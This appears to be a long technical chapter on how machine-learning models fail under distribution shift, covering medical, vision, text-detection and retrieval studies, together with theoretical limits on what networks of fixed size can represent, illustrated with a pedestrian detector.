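Developers can measure the effect of a shift by testing one model on two labelled test sets, one from the training distribution and one from elsewhere. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) kept the shift very small by building a second ImageNet test set that followed the original procedure as closely as they could manage. The accuracy of existing networks was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) brings together ten datasets with shifts that occur in actual use, such as testing on tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data.

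In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many models by their accuracy on an ordinary test and on a shifted one. For many shifts the points lie close to a straight line, so the model that does better on the ordinary test usually does better on the shifted one too. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes that this is useful because developers who have fitted the line can predict a model's accuracy under the shift from its ordinary accuracy. For example, a team that had tested ten pedestrian detectors on both daytime and labelled night images could estimate an eleventh detector's night accuracy from its daytime accuracy, but only for that kind of night image.

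### Where the line breaks

The pattern has exceptions. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported real datasets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse under shift. A similar mismatch can occur within a single training run. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares saved versions of one model by perplexity, which is low when a model gives the correct outputs a high probability. On familiar data, perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with the model's F1 score (a measure of correct classification), so perplexity fell as classification improved. On unfamiliar data, the version with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities. The model had become more confident during training, and confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply even if the model makes no more mistakes than before.

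Differences in overall accuracy also make it hard to tell whether robustness to one shift carries over to another. A detector that does well in both snow and fog, for example, may simply be more accurate overall. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that language models that do better on familiar data tend to do better on unfamiliar data too, which makes results on any two shifted tests look related. It therefore removes the effect of performance on familiar data before comparing those results.

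Ranking models under shift is easier than estimating their accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that calibration error rose greatly on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, and on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells. A method based on how often networks agree still put the models in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images under covariate shift. The best was off by 6.5 percentage points on average and the runner-up by 6.7. Both errors are several times the detector's whole miss rate of 1.7%.

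### Whether pretraining removes the problem

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, did far better under shift than the line predicted. One version had the same ImageNet accuracy as a conventional network, 76.2%, but scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with 37.7% for the conventional network.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested several possible reasons for this gain, including the captions, the training loss and the size of the dataset, and found that the diversity of the training images explained most of it. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) removed drawings and other renditions from the training images. CLIP models trained on the remaining photographs lost much of their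 advantage on renditions, so ImageNet-R was hardly a shift for the original CLIP. A pedestrian detector built on such a model would benefit from the street images on the internet, but these probably include few frames taken at night through a wet windscreen.

It is harder to define a shift for large models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that these models are trained in several stages, and that an input can resemble the data from one stage but not another. For example, a coding request in an odd format may resemble the pretraining text but none of the later examples of instructions. The model may then have learned the answer and still not follow the instruction. Developers also often keep their pretraining data secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a test lies outside it.

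Pretraining is now used for tabular data as well. A tabular foundation model learns from many tables, often synthetic, and then makes predictions for a new table from labelled rows that the user supplies, without further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of these models on three datasets from the TableShift collection. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

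AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift. The largest drop was in predicting high lead levels in children's blood, where the test children came from households at a different poverty level than the training children. The smallest was in predicting voter turnout in the Southern states from data on other regions. As with older methods, models with a higher AUC without shift also tended to have a higher AUC under shift.

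The third dataset, HELOC, concerns the repayment of home loans, and Loza and colleagues classify its shift as label shift. But pure label shift cannot change AUC, which depends only on how scores are distributed within each class. Any measured drop must therefore come from some other difference between the borrowers or from chance. Chance is possible because the ordinary test set has only 278 people, which gives an AUC near 0.72 a standard error of about 0.03. All nine models share that test set, so one unrepresentative sample could move all nine results together.

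The study provides no evidence that these models are immune to shift, but its report contains two contradictions. It says that every model got worse on every dataset, yet also reports that some improved slightly. It finds no robustness advantage from pretraining on real tables, but counts TabFM as pretrained on real data after describing its training data as synthetic. The study also has no results for TabFM and LimiX on the voting data because they needed too much computing power.

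### Instructions from other times, users and places

Language models face a shift whenever people start asking for different things. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI models. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one set of requests and tested them on requests from a later period, another group of users or another region. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of the same base model trained on requests like those in the test.

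| Shift | Lost to the rival | Won | Similarity of requests (random samples: 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| Other user group | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Other region | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

Seegmiller and Preum describe these as large performance drops, with an average loss rate of 73%. The figures are shares of comparisons lost, not falls in accuracy. A model would lose every comparison whether its answers were always slightly worse or useless.

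The comparison over time was also milder by design, since the rival's training data covered both the earlier and later months. Within that comparison, longer delays went with less similar requests and more losses. Across kinds of shift, similarity predicted losses poorly. Requests from different user groups were more alike than requests from different periods, but the loss rate between user groups was twice as high. One possible reason is that heavy users often resend the same template, so the rival may have trained on near copies of the test requests. Language may explain part of the regional result. The study was meant to include only English requests, but its example from Paris is in French.

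### Detectors of AI-written text

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained an ordinary language classifier, RoBERTa, to distinguish human from machine writing. It matched or beat most of the specialised detectors on the benchmarks those detectors came with. They then tested each trained classifier on the other benchmarks, where the topics and the models that wrote the text can differ. The table gives the share of machine-written texts detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts.

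| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (ten kinds of text) | FAID (academic writing) | MIRAGE (five kinds of text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

AUC often doesn't show how much performance falls under shift. The classifier trained on MIRAGE had an AUC of 0.920 on FAID but found only 4.2% of the machine-written texts at the strict threshold.

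In a narrower test, Shen and colleagues kept the same text generators and changed only the topic, training on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and testing on the tenth. The average detection rate was 58.8%, ranging from 27.4% to 86.6% depending on which kind they left out. Of 5,000 human texts in these tests, 60.4% received at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. A school that applied a fixed 95% threshold to such texts would falsely accuse most of the honest writers.

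Combining training data from several benchmarks helped but left a large gap. Shen and colleagues adapted a second classifier using ten labelled examples of each class from the new kind of text. Combining its output with that of the first classifier raised the average detection rate to 69.0%. Not every shift lowered the detection rate. The classifier trained on MAGE found 89.6% of the machine-written texts in HC3, a collection of early ChatGPT answers, which is a higher share than it found in MAGE itself. Early ChatGPT's text was probably easier to recognise than that of the 27 generators in MAGE.

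### Agents in new disciplines

Some recent systems lose very little performance under shift. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can rerun the code behind a research paper and report the right results. It covers computer science, medicine and social science. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the benchmark and added CORE-Bench OOD, a set of 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science.

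Twelve configurations of OpenAI's Codex agent, built on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, averaged 94.0% accuracy on the corrected original set and 90.8% on the new disciplines, a difference of less than one task in 19. Four configurations did better on the new tasks, and two solved all of them.

With so few tasks, even a perfect score has a 95% confidence interval that reaches down to 83%, so a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed. Nadgir and colleagues also removed five of the new tasks because they contained errors, but they found those errors by examining the agents' failures, and removing tasks found this way can only raise the scores. Still, any drop was far smaller than the collapse of the text detectors. The most likely explanation is again coverage. Although the tasks are new to the benchmark, the model's training data includes much of the world's public software, and with it code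 from physics and engineering.

### Deployed medical models

Some of the best field evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals eventually learn which patients were ill. The Epic Sepsis Model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at hundreds of US hospitals. Its developer reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined AUC of 0.65 from outside studies, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

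The second version of the sepsis model lets each hospital fine-tune it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version did better than the old one at all four. All four had fine-tuned it, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from local data and how much from the new design.

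Even after this tuning, the alarm had to sound at a score of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory in Atlanta to catch 60% of sepsis cases. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%, and the unchanged AUC would not have revealed the problem.

Data from a later time can have the same effect as data from a distant place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography model in the British health service. The researchers set the model's threshold on images from 2016 and ran it in the background on new patients in 2023. It would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two screening services for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The AUC was 0.98 in both periods. After about two weeks the researchers raised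 the threshold, and the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The calibration slope in the table is 1 if differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk, and below 1 if the predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.71, a patient with ten times the predicted odds of another has only about five times the actual odds.

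| Model | AUC before release | AUC after month 6 | Slope before release | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome from CT and MR images | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

For the first two models, the slope fell below 0.9 within the first six months, while the AUC dropped by only 0.01. The decline correlated more closely with missing and late input data than with changes in the patients. When nurses record a vital sign an hour later than before, it is missing when the model makes its prediction, even if the patients haven't changed.

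These are associations from one organisation, and part of the decline could come from staff preventing transfers to intensive care, which the ward model predicts. If staff respond to a high score and prevent the transfer, the prediction counts as too high, so a useful alarm can look badly calibrated.

Performance often declines over time, but not always. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, and warns against reading this as the share of medical tools that will do so. The figure also doesn't show how much they got worse. Google's model for diabetic eye disease has held up well in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 from more than 600,000 patients and found that the model detected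 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. Other products for the same disease vary widely. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* found that different algorithms detected between 59.7% and 97.7% of cases in India.

### Thresholds and hidden groups

Much of the spread in these results comes from the choice of measure. If a new camera or a new year lowers all scores equally, the order of the cases stays the same and so does the AUC, but a model with a fixed threshold now misses cases it used to catch. A pedestrian detector also uses a fixed threshold, drawing a box only when its score exceeds it. Results at a fixed threshold are therefore the relevant ones for safety, and they tend to be worse. The drop also depends on whether the training data covered the new conditions, as they did for CLIP and probably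 for the coding agents.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, show how an average can hide a failure of this kind. They applied a commercial mammography model to 22,673 past screenings from a Swiss programme that used three makes of X-ray device, with the same threshold for all three.

| Device | Cancers | Detected by the model | Healthy women correctly cleared | Detected with a threshold for each device |
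|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% | 76.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| All | 130 | 83.8% | 81.8% | 85.4% |

According to the manufacturer, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices. Images from the Philips device received much lower scores, so the model missed a third of the cancers there at the common threshold. The low scores also meant fewer false alarms, so balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was only slightly lower for Philips (80.5%) than for the others (about 84%). A separate threshold for Philips recovered only four of the twelve missed cancers, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some devices may be unsuitable for the model altogether.

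A smaller affected group would have moved the average even less. Developers can detect such a failure by separating results by device, or by type of camera in a fleet of cars, but only if they recorded which device took each image and labelled enough cases from it. Even with 35 cancers on the Philips device, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate on that device runs from 48% to 81%.

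## What a network of given size and design can represent

More images from the Philips device would help the mammography model only if some setting of its parameters works well on all three makes of device. Burton's list of causes allows that there may be no such setting, while Abrecht and colleagues treat deep networks as universal approximators. These positions are compatible because the universal approximation theorem puts no limit on the size of the network, whereas a car or a hospital uses a network of a fixed size and design.

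### The universal approximation theorem

Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok (2020) state in *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set K of inputs, and any positive number ε, there is a neural network whose output is within ε of f(x) for every x in K. One hidden layer is enough. According to Jiao and colleagues, any continuous activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit) works as long as it is not a polynomial.

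With a single input x, a ReLU, the most common kind of unit, computes max(0, x − t), which is zero up to t and a straight line after it. A weighted sum of ReLUs is a chain of straight segments, and each unit adds one bend. Suppose a function f is defined between 0 and 1 and its slope stays between −1 and 1. A chain of five segments that meets f at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1 is never more than 0.1 away from it.

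The network needed depends on the target function and the required accuracy. Gühring and colleagues note that its width generally grows as the required error shrinks, and that no fixed width works for all targets. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the network. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes approximation theory as concerned with what a network can represent, before any question of training.

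The theorem's other two conditions are easy to meet for camera images. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the inputs are bounded. A camera can also produce only finitely many different digital images, and any assignment of outputs to finitely many points extends to a continuous function. So for any desired accuracy, some network computes the pedestrian detector's target function to that accuracy, but it may be far too large to build.

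### How size grows with accuracy

Five segments were enough for one input. For two inputs, the same spacing gives a grid of 25 squares, and for d inputs it gives 5^d cells. Approximation theorists call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

A theorem by Dmitry Yarotsky, which Jiao and colleagues review, puts the growth in terms of parameters. Let N be the number of parameters, and let r be the number of times one can differentiate the target with all derivatives staying within a fixed bound. ReLU networks can then reach a worst-case error of about N^(−r/d), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. To reach an error of ε, they therefore need about

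N ≈ ε^(−d/r)

For r = 1 and an error of 0.1, a network needs about 100 parameters with two inputs and about 10 billion with ten. For a smoother function with r = 5, a network with ten inputs needs only about 100.

For targets with bounded slope, adding depth reduces the error faster than adding width. Jiao and colleagues also report an error of about (W × L)^(−2/d) for a network of width W and depth L, which has roughly N = W² × L parameters. The error therefore falls as N^(−1/d), as before, if developers increase only the width, but as N^(−2/d) if they increase only the depth. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Network Approximation in Terms of Intrinsic Parameters*, describe the faster rate as nearly the best possible for ReLU networks.

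| Inputs | Parameters for an error of 0.1, widening the network | Parameters for an error of 0.1, deepening the network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 100,000 |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | 10 billion |

The table leaves out constants, which can be enormous. Parameter counts can also be misleading. In one construction by Shen and colleagues, only ten parameters depend on the target function when it has ten inputs and a slope of at most 1, and the average error is 0.1. But the rest of the network, which is the same for every target, has about 3 × 10²⁶ parameters. In another construction, only three parameters depend on the target, but they need extremely high precision.

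Counting bits gives a lower limit on network size that holds for every architecture and training method and relies on no unproved assumption. Dividing the ten-dimensional unit cube into cells with sides of 0.2 gives 5¹⁰ cells, or about 9.8 million. Each cell contains a small cone of height 0.1 and slope 1 that points either up or down, and each choice of directions gives a different function. Any two of these functions differ by 0.2 at the centre of some cell, so no single network can approximate both with an error below 0.1. To reach that accuracy for every function in the set, the parameters that depend on the target must hold at least 5¹⁰ bits, which takes about 305,000 parameters of 32 bits each.

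Real detectors work with millions of parameters, although by the same reasoning a detector whose input is several million numbers would need more parameters than there are atoms in the universe. The bound applies to the hardest function with a limited slope, and a cube full of randomly pointing cones has no pattern to exploit. Street images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, mostly in the position, pose and lighting of familiar objects. The rest of the cube is nearly all visual noise, and a detector can be useful without being accurate there.

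Two results show how much structure in the target can help. Andrew Barron proved that for functions with limited rapid oscillation (the exact condition concerns their Fourier transform), the root-mean-square error falls as one over the square root of the number of units, however many inputs there are. An error of 0.1 then takes about 100 units, again apart from a constant, and this constant may itself be large when there are many inputs. The other example is parity, which is whether an even or odd number of yes-or-no inputs are "yes". Parity flips whenever any single input changes, so it looks as irregular as a function can be. But it depends only on the count, and Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, give a formula by which a single layer of 100 ReLUs computes the parity of 100 inputs exactly. (Training may still fail to find it.)

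No known formula converts this kind of structure into the network size a pedestrian detector needs. In practice, developers train networks of several sizes and see at what size the errors stop falling.

### Targets that jump

Many correct outputs change abruptly with a small change in the input. KITTI's minimum box height is 25 pixels, for example, so a person slightly shorter than that gets no box. A network built from the usual units computes a continuous function, so its score has to pass through all the values between "box" and "no box".

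Suppose the target is 0 for inputs below some point and 1 from that point on. The network's value at the jump must differ from 0 or from 1 by at least 0.5, so the error near the jump is at least 0.5, however large the network is. If the network's slope is at most 50, its output needs a distance of at least 0.8/50 = 0.016 to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and the error exceeds 0.1 throughout that stretch. Shrinking the stretch to 0.001 would require a slope of 800. Tiny changes in the input, such as sensor noise, could then change the output completely, which is the kind of brittleness that safety engineers want to avoid.

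Applying a threshold to the network's output removes much of the problem for yes-or-no decisions. If the detector draws a box whenever the score exceeds 0.5, only the point where the score crosses 0.5 matters, and the network can in principle put that point in exactly the right place.

Continuous outputs are more dangerous. A network might turn the position of an obstacle directly into a steering angle. If the obstacle is slightly to the left, the car should steer 5° to the right, and if it is slightly to the right, 5° to the left. As the obstacle moves from left to right, a continuous network's output has to pass through zero, so at some position the car drives straight at it. Engineers can avoid this by having the network score each way around the obstacle and letting a separate step choose one.

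Sometimes the target function jumps only because of how engineers encode the answer. If a network outputs the direction a pedestrian is facing as an angle between 0° and 360°, two nearly identical headings can have the values 359° and 1°. A continuous network that moves from one value to the other passes through 180°, the opposite direction. Using the sine and cosine of the angle as outputs instead makes the target continuous.

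A common encoding of three-dimensional rotations is the unit quaternion, four numbers that include the cosine of half the rotation angle. A full turn around an axis returns an object to its original orientation, but half the angle has gone from 0° to 180°, so every nonzero number has changed sign. Each orientation therefore has two encodings, and any rule that picks one of them for every orientation has to jump somewhere. Topological arguments show that every encoding with four or fewer numbers has such a jump. Six numbers are enough to avoid it, for example the first two columns of the rotation matrix. This limit comes from the encoding, not from networks in general, so changing the output format removes it.

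### Small average error, large error in rare cases

The universal approximation theorem limits the error at every input, while training reduces only an average. Gühring and colleagues report versions of the theorem that limit the average error under a probability distribution, and these cover target functions with jumps. In the example with a slope of 50, a straight ramp through the jump has an average error of only 0.005 if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but its largest error is still 0.5.

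A network may need far more parameters to be accurate in the worst case than on average. Shen and colleagues prove their main result for both the average and the worst-case error. With ten inputs, the fixed parts of their worst-case network have over 100,000 times as many parameters as those of their average-error network. These are the sizes of two particular constructions, so a better one might narrow the difference.

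When a model class is too small to represent the whole task, minimising the average error determines which part of the task the network gets wrong. Suppose 3 in 10,000 image crops show a person lying on the road, and a small network can learn one of two rules. Rule A is right on every ordinary crop but misses every person lying down, so its average error is 0.03%. Rule B finds those people but is wrong on 1% of ordinary crops. Training on a representative sample favours rule A, however large the sample.

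Giving extra weight to people lying down only moves the error. Once each of their crops counts more than about 33 times as much as an ordinary one, training favours rule B, and the detector starts to make mistakes on 1% of everything else. Only a larger or better designed network can avoid both kinds of error, whereas a network that merely lacks examples of critical scenarios could learn them if it had enough. Abrecht and colleagues mention that developers face a conflict between rare, critical cases and the bulk of the distribution when they build a model, and they want developers to justify such choices with evidence about possible side effects.

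### Transformers and step-by-step reasoning

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) can take in information from other tokens. A single pass goes through a fixed number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard.

A transformer takes roughly n² operations to process a text of n tokens in one pass, because each layer compares tokens in pairs. The time hierarchy theorem, a basic result of complexity theory, implies that some problems solvable in about n³ steps cannot be solved in about n². A transformer with fixed parameters therefore cannot solve those problems at every length in a single pass. This result does not depend on any unproven conjecture, although the problems used in the proof are artificial.

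For more natural tasks, the known limits usually depend on a conjecture. One example is reading a long list of reorderings of five cups and giving their final order. A transformer of fixed depth, with numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text length, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using gates that count their inputs. Tracking the cups is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. If the two classes differ, as complexity theorists generally expect, no such transformer can track the cups through lists of every length. This would not rule out success on all lists up to some length, which may be all that a user needs.

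Step-by-step reasoning gets around the fixed depth. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each reordering, every new token starts another pass through the layers, and each pass only has to apply one reordering to an order already in the text. The number of layers applied in sequence then grows with the length of the answer. Given enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation that an ordinary computer finishes in polynomial time.

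A chatbot usually has time for the steps, but the detector in an emergency braking system must process each camera frame within a few hundredths of a second, so it is limited to what its layers can compute in one pass.

### One vector per document

In document search, developers limit the size of a network's output as well as the size of the network. Most neural search systems turn each document into a single vector of dimension d, called an embedding, and store it. A second network, the query encoder, turns a search query into a vector of the same dimension. The system then returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest inner product (the sum of the products of corresponding entries) with the query's vector.

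Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a lower limit on d. Suppose there are n documents, all vectors have length 1, and every possible set of k documents is the correct answer to some query. Suppose also that the lowest score inside the correct set always exceeds the highest score outside it by at least 2γ. Then

d ≥ log(number of sets of k documents) / log(1 + 1/γ)

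The proof compares volumes. Any two different sets each contain a document that the other lacks, and their queries must rank these two documents in opposite orders. The required gap means that the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query vectors do not overlap. These balls all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

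For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the bound is 12 dimensions for k = 2, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. Weller and colleagues note that most embeddings for web search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions and that the largest in research have about 4,096. They conclude that single vectors will fail as users ask for more combinations of documents.

Later work has weakened this conclusion. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, show that when there are far more than k documents, the gap cannot exceed about 1/√k, whatever the embedding's dimension. For k = 100 this limit is 0.1, but γ = 0.1 requires a gap of 0.2. No embedding can provide that gap once k is above about 25, so the figures of 425 and 3,296 are lower limits for a gap that cannot be achieved.

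*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that, up to constant factors, k × log(n/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient for the best possible gap. For k = 10, going from a million documents to a billion raises this number by only 60%, which helps explain why embeddings of about 1,000 dimensions work for very large collections.

If correct documents can outscore the others by any margin, however small, the dimension need not grow with the number of documents. Suppose each query has two correct documents (k = 2), and each document has a different number t and is stored as the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve the documents numbered a and b, a query can score each document by −(t − a)²(t − b)², which is zero for those two and negative for all others. Expanding this score gives a weighted sum of the four stored numbers plus a constant.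 The constant does not affect the ranking, so a query vector made of the four weights ranks the documents correctly. The weakness is again precision. For a similar construction with five dimensions and 50,000 documents, a formula by Bangachev and colleagues guarantees a margin of only about 7 × 10⁻²¹, far too small for the number formats that search systems use.

### The LIMIT results

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test the limit on real models. It has 50,000 short profiles of people and what they like, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?". Each query has two correct answers, drawn from a group of 46 people because that group forms 1,035 pairs, just enough to give each query a different pair.

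The best single-vector models struggled to find even 20% of the correct profiles in their first 100 results. Even when the collection held only the 46 relevant profiles, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the correct ones in the top two. *Latent Terms*, a 2026 study that repeated the test, confirms that single-vector models performed very poorly and reports that BM25, a decades-old keyword-matching method, found 96.5% of the correct profiles in its first 100 results.

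Keyword search is not a general solution. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, the score of the keyword-search method BM25 fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for the embedding model Qwen3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly, but no system can process a whole web-scale collection for each search.

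The dimension limit does not seem to explain these scores, although larger embeddings did perform better. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that five dimensions are enough to represent LIMIT's correct answers. When Weller and colleagues optimised vectors directly on the answers for the 46 profiles, the vectors needed only 12 dimensions, while the models they tested had at least 1,024 at full size.

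Training on similar data gave conflicting results. The table shows how many correct profiles the models found for test queries after such training.

| Study | Test | Single-vector model | Multi-vector model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weller and colleagues | First 10 results, new attributes | up to 2.8% | not trained |
| S and colleagues | First 10 results, random split of LIMIT | about 40% | 98% |
| Wikum and colleagues | First 2 results, random split of LIMIT | 6.8% | 99.8% |

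Multi-vector models store one vector per token. They match each query token with the most similar document token and add up the scores. This makes it easy to find "apples" in a list of 48 things that a person likes, whereas a single vector has to blend all 48. The results for single-vector models are hard to compare because the studies used different models, splits and cut-offs. Weller and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar data is not the problem, while S and colleagues conclude that it is a large part of the problem. The rise from about 1% to 40% fits the second view better, but even 40% is poor for such a simple task. The training also lowered the single-vector model's score on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, by more than 40%, compared with only about 1% for the multi-vector model.

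Wikum and colleagues separated the limits of the vectors from those of the encoder. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all of the 20 datasets they tested, these vectors found at least 95% of the correct documents, even with a small document encoder of 768 dimensions. The query encoders rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%. The comparison shows that the dimension of the vectors was not the obstacle. It does not prove that a good encoder of practical size exists, because computing the vectors for all queries with one network is much harder than choosing each vector separately when the answers are known.

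A single vector is still inherently the wrong design for some tasks. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) describes a family of tasks for which single vectors must be exponentially large, while multi-vector representations stay manageable in size. In its experiments, a multi-vector model found on average about twice as many correct documents in the first two results as two single-vector models, although all three had been fine-tuned for the task.

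### Finding the error floor

In the hypothetical breakdown of the pedestrian detector's miss rate, 0.3 percentage points came from the model class. If the developers collect ten times as many images, the 0.6 points from the finite sample should shrink, but the 0.3 points will remain until they change the network.

A network that cannot represent the target keeps failing on some training images, however often training repeats them. Persistent training errors can therefore be a first indication of this limit, although wrong labels and stopping training too early also cause them. In contrast, a fine-tuned Qwen3 query encoder in Wikum and colleagues' study fitted its training data well but did poorly on new data. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult search questions, it found 98% of the correct documents for its training queries but only 25% for new ones. A larger model class would not obviously help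 there.

Engineers can predict some of the errors before testing. If the target output jumps, they know the network will be unreliable near the jump, for example when an obstacle is straight ahead or a heading is close to 0°. They can test those inputs densely or change the output format. If the network is too small, they can't list the failing cases in advance, because those depend on the mix of training data. They can instead train a larger network on the same images and look for people that it reliably detects and the smaller one misses.

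## Missing input information and functions that training fails to find

If the larger network misses the same people as the smaller one, size is probably not the problem. The images may not show enough to identify those people, or training may have failed to find a function that both networks can represent.

### The lowest possible error

Suppose that many image patches look identical to the detector and that 30% of them contain a pedestrian. A fixed function gives all of them the same answer. It is wrong for 70% of them if it answers "pedestrian" and for 30% if it answers "no pedestrian". Guessing at random doesn't help. A detector that answers "pedestrian" with probability a is wrong with probability

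0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

which is lowest, at 30%, when a is zero.

If a share p of the patches with a given appearance contain a pedestrian, the lowest possible error for that appearance is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The average of these minimums over all appearances is the irreducible error for two classes, also called the Bayes error. A detector that reports a probability also has a minimum error. On patches of which 30% contain a pedestrian, a detector that correctly reports 30% has a mean squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) shows that this part of the error is the same for every prediction rule. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) proves the equivalent for the logarithmic loss, that no increase in model complexity or computing power can lower the irreducible part.

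If a missed person counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, the best answer changes. Answering "no pedestrian" has an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6, while answering "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 0.7. The detector should then report a pedestrian whenever p exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. The severity weights that Abrecht and colleagues describe have this effect. The detector no longer misses anyone in these patches, but they are as ambiguous as before, so 70% of its reports there are false alarms.

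### What the input leaves out

A parked van can hide all of a person except a shoulder. Distance also reduces the detail in an image. A camera that shows a person as 170 pixels tall at 10 metres shows the same person as 17 pixels tall at 100 metres. A system that also has to predict movement lacks information about intentions. A woman standing at the kerb looks the same in a single image whether she is about to cross or waiting for a bus.

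Adding a sensor changes the input and can therefore lower the minimum error rate. Suppose a thermal camera registers warmth in 90% of the ambiguous patches with a pedestrian and in 10% of those without. Out of 100 patches, 27 with a pedestrian and 7 without are warm, while 3 with a pedestrian and 63 without are cold. Answering "pedestrian" only for the warm patches gives 7 + 3 = 10 errors, so the minimum error rate falls from 30% to 10%.

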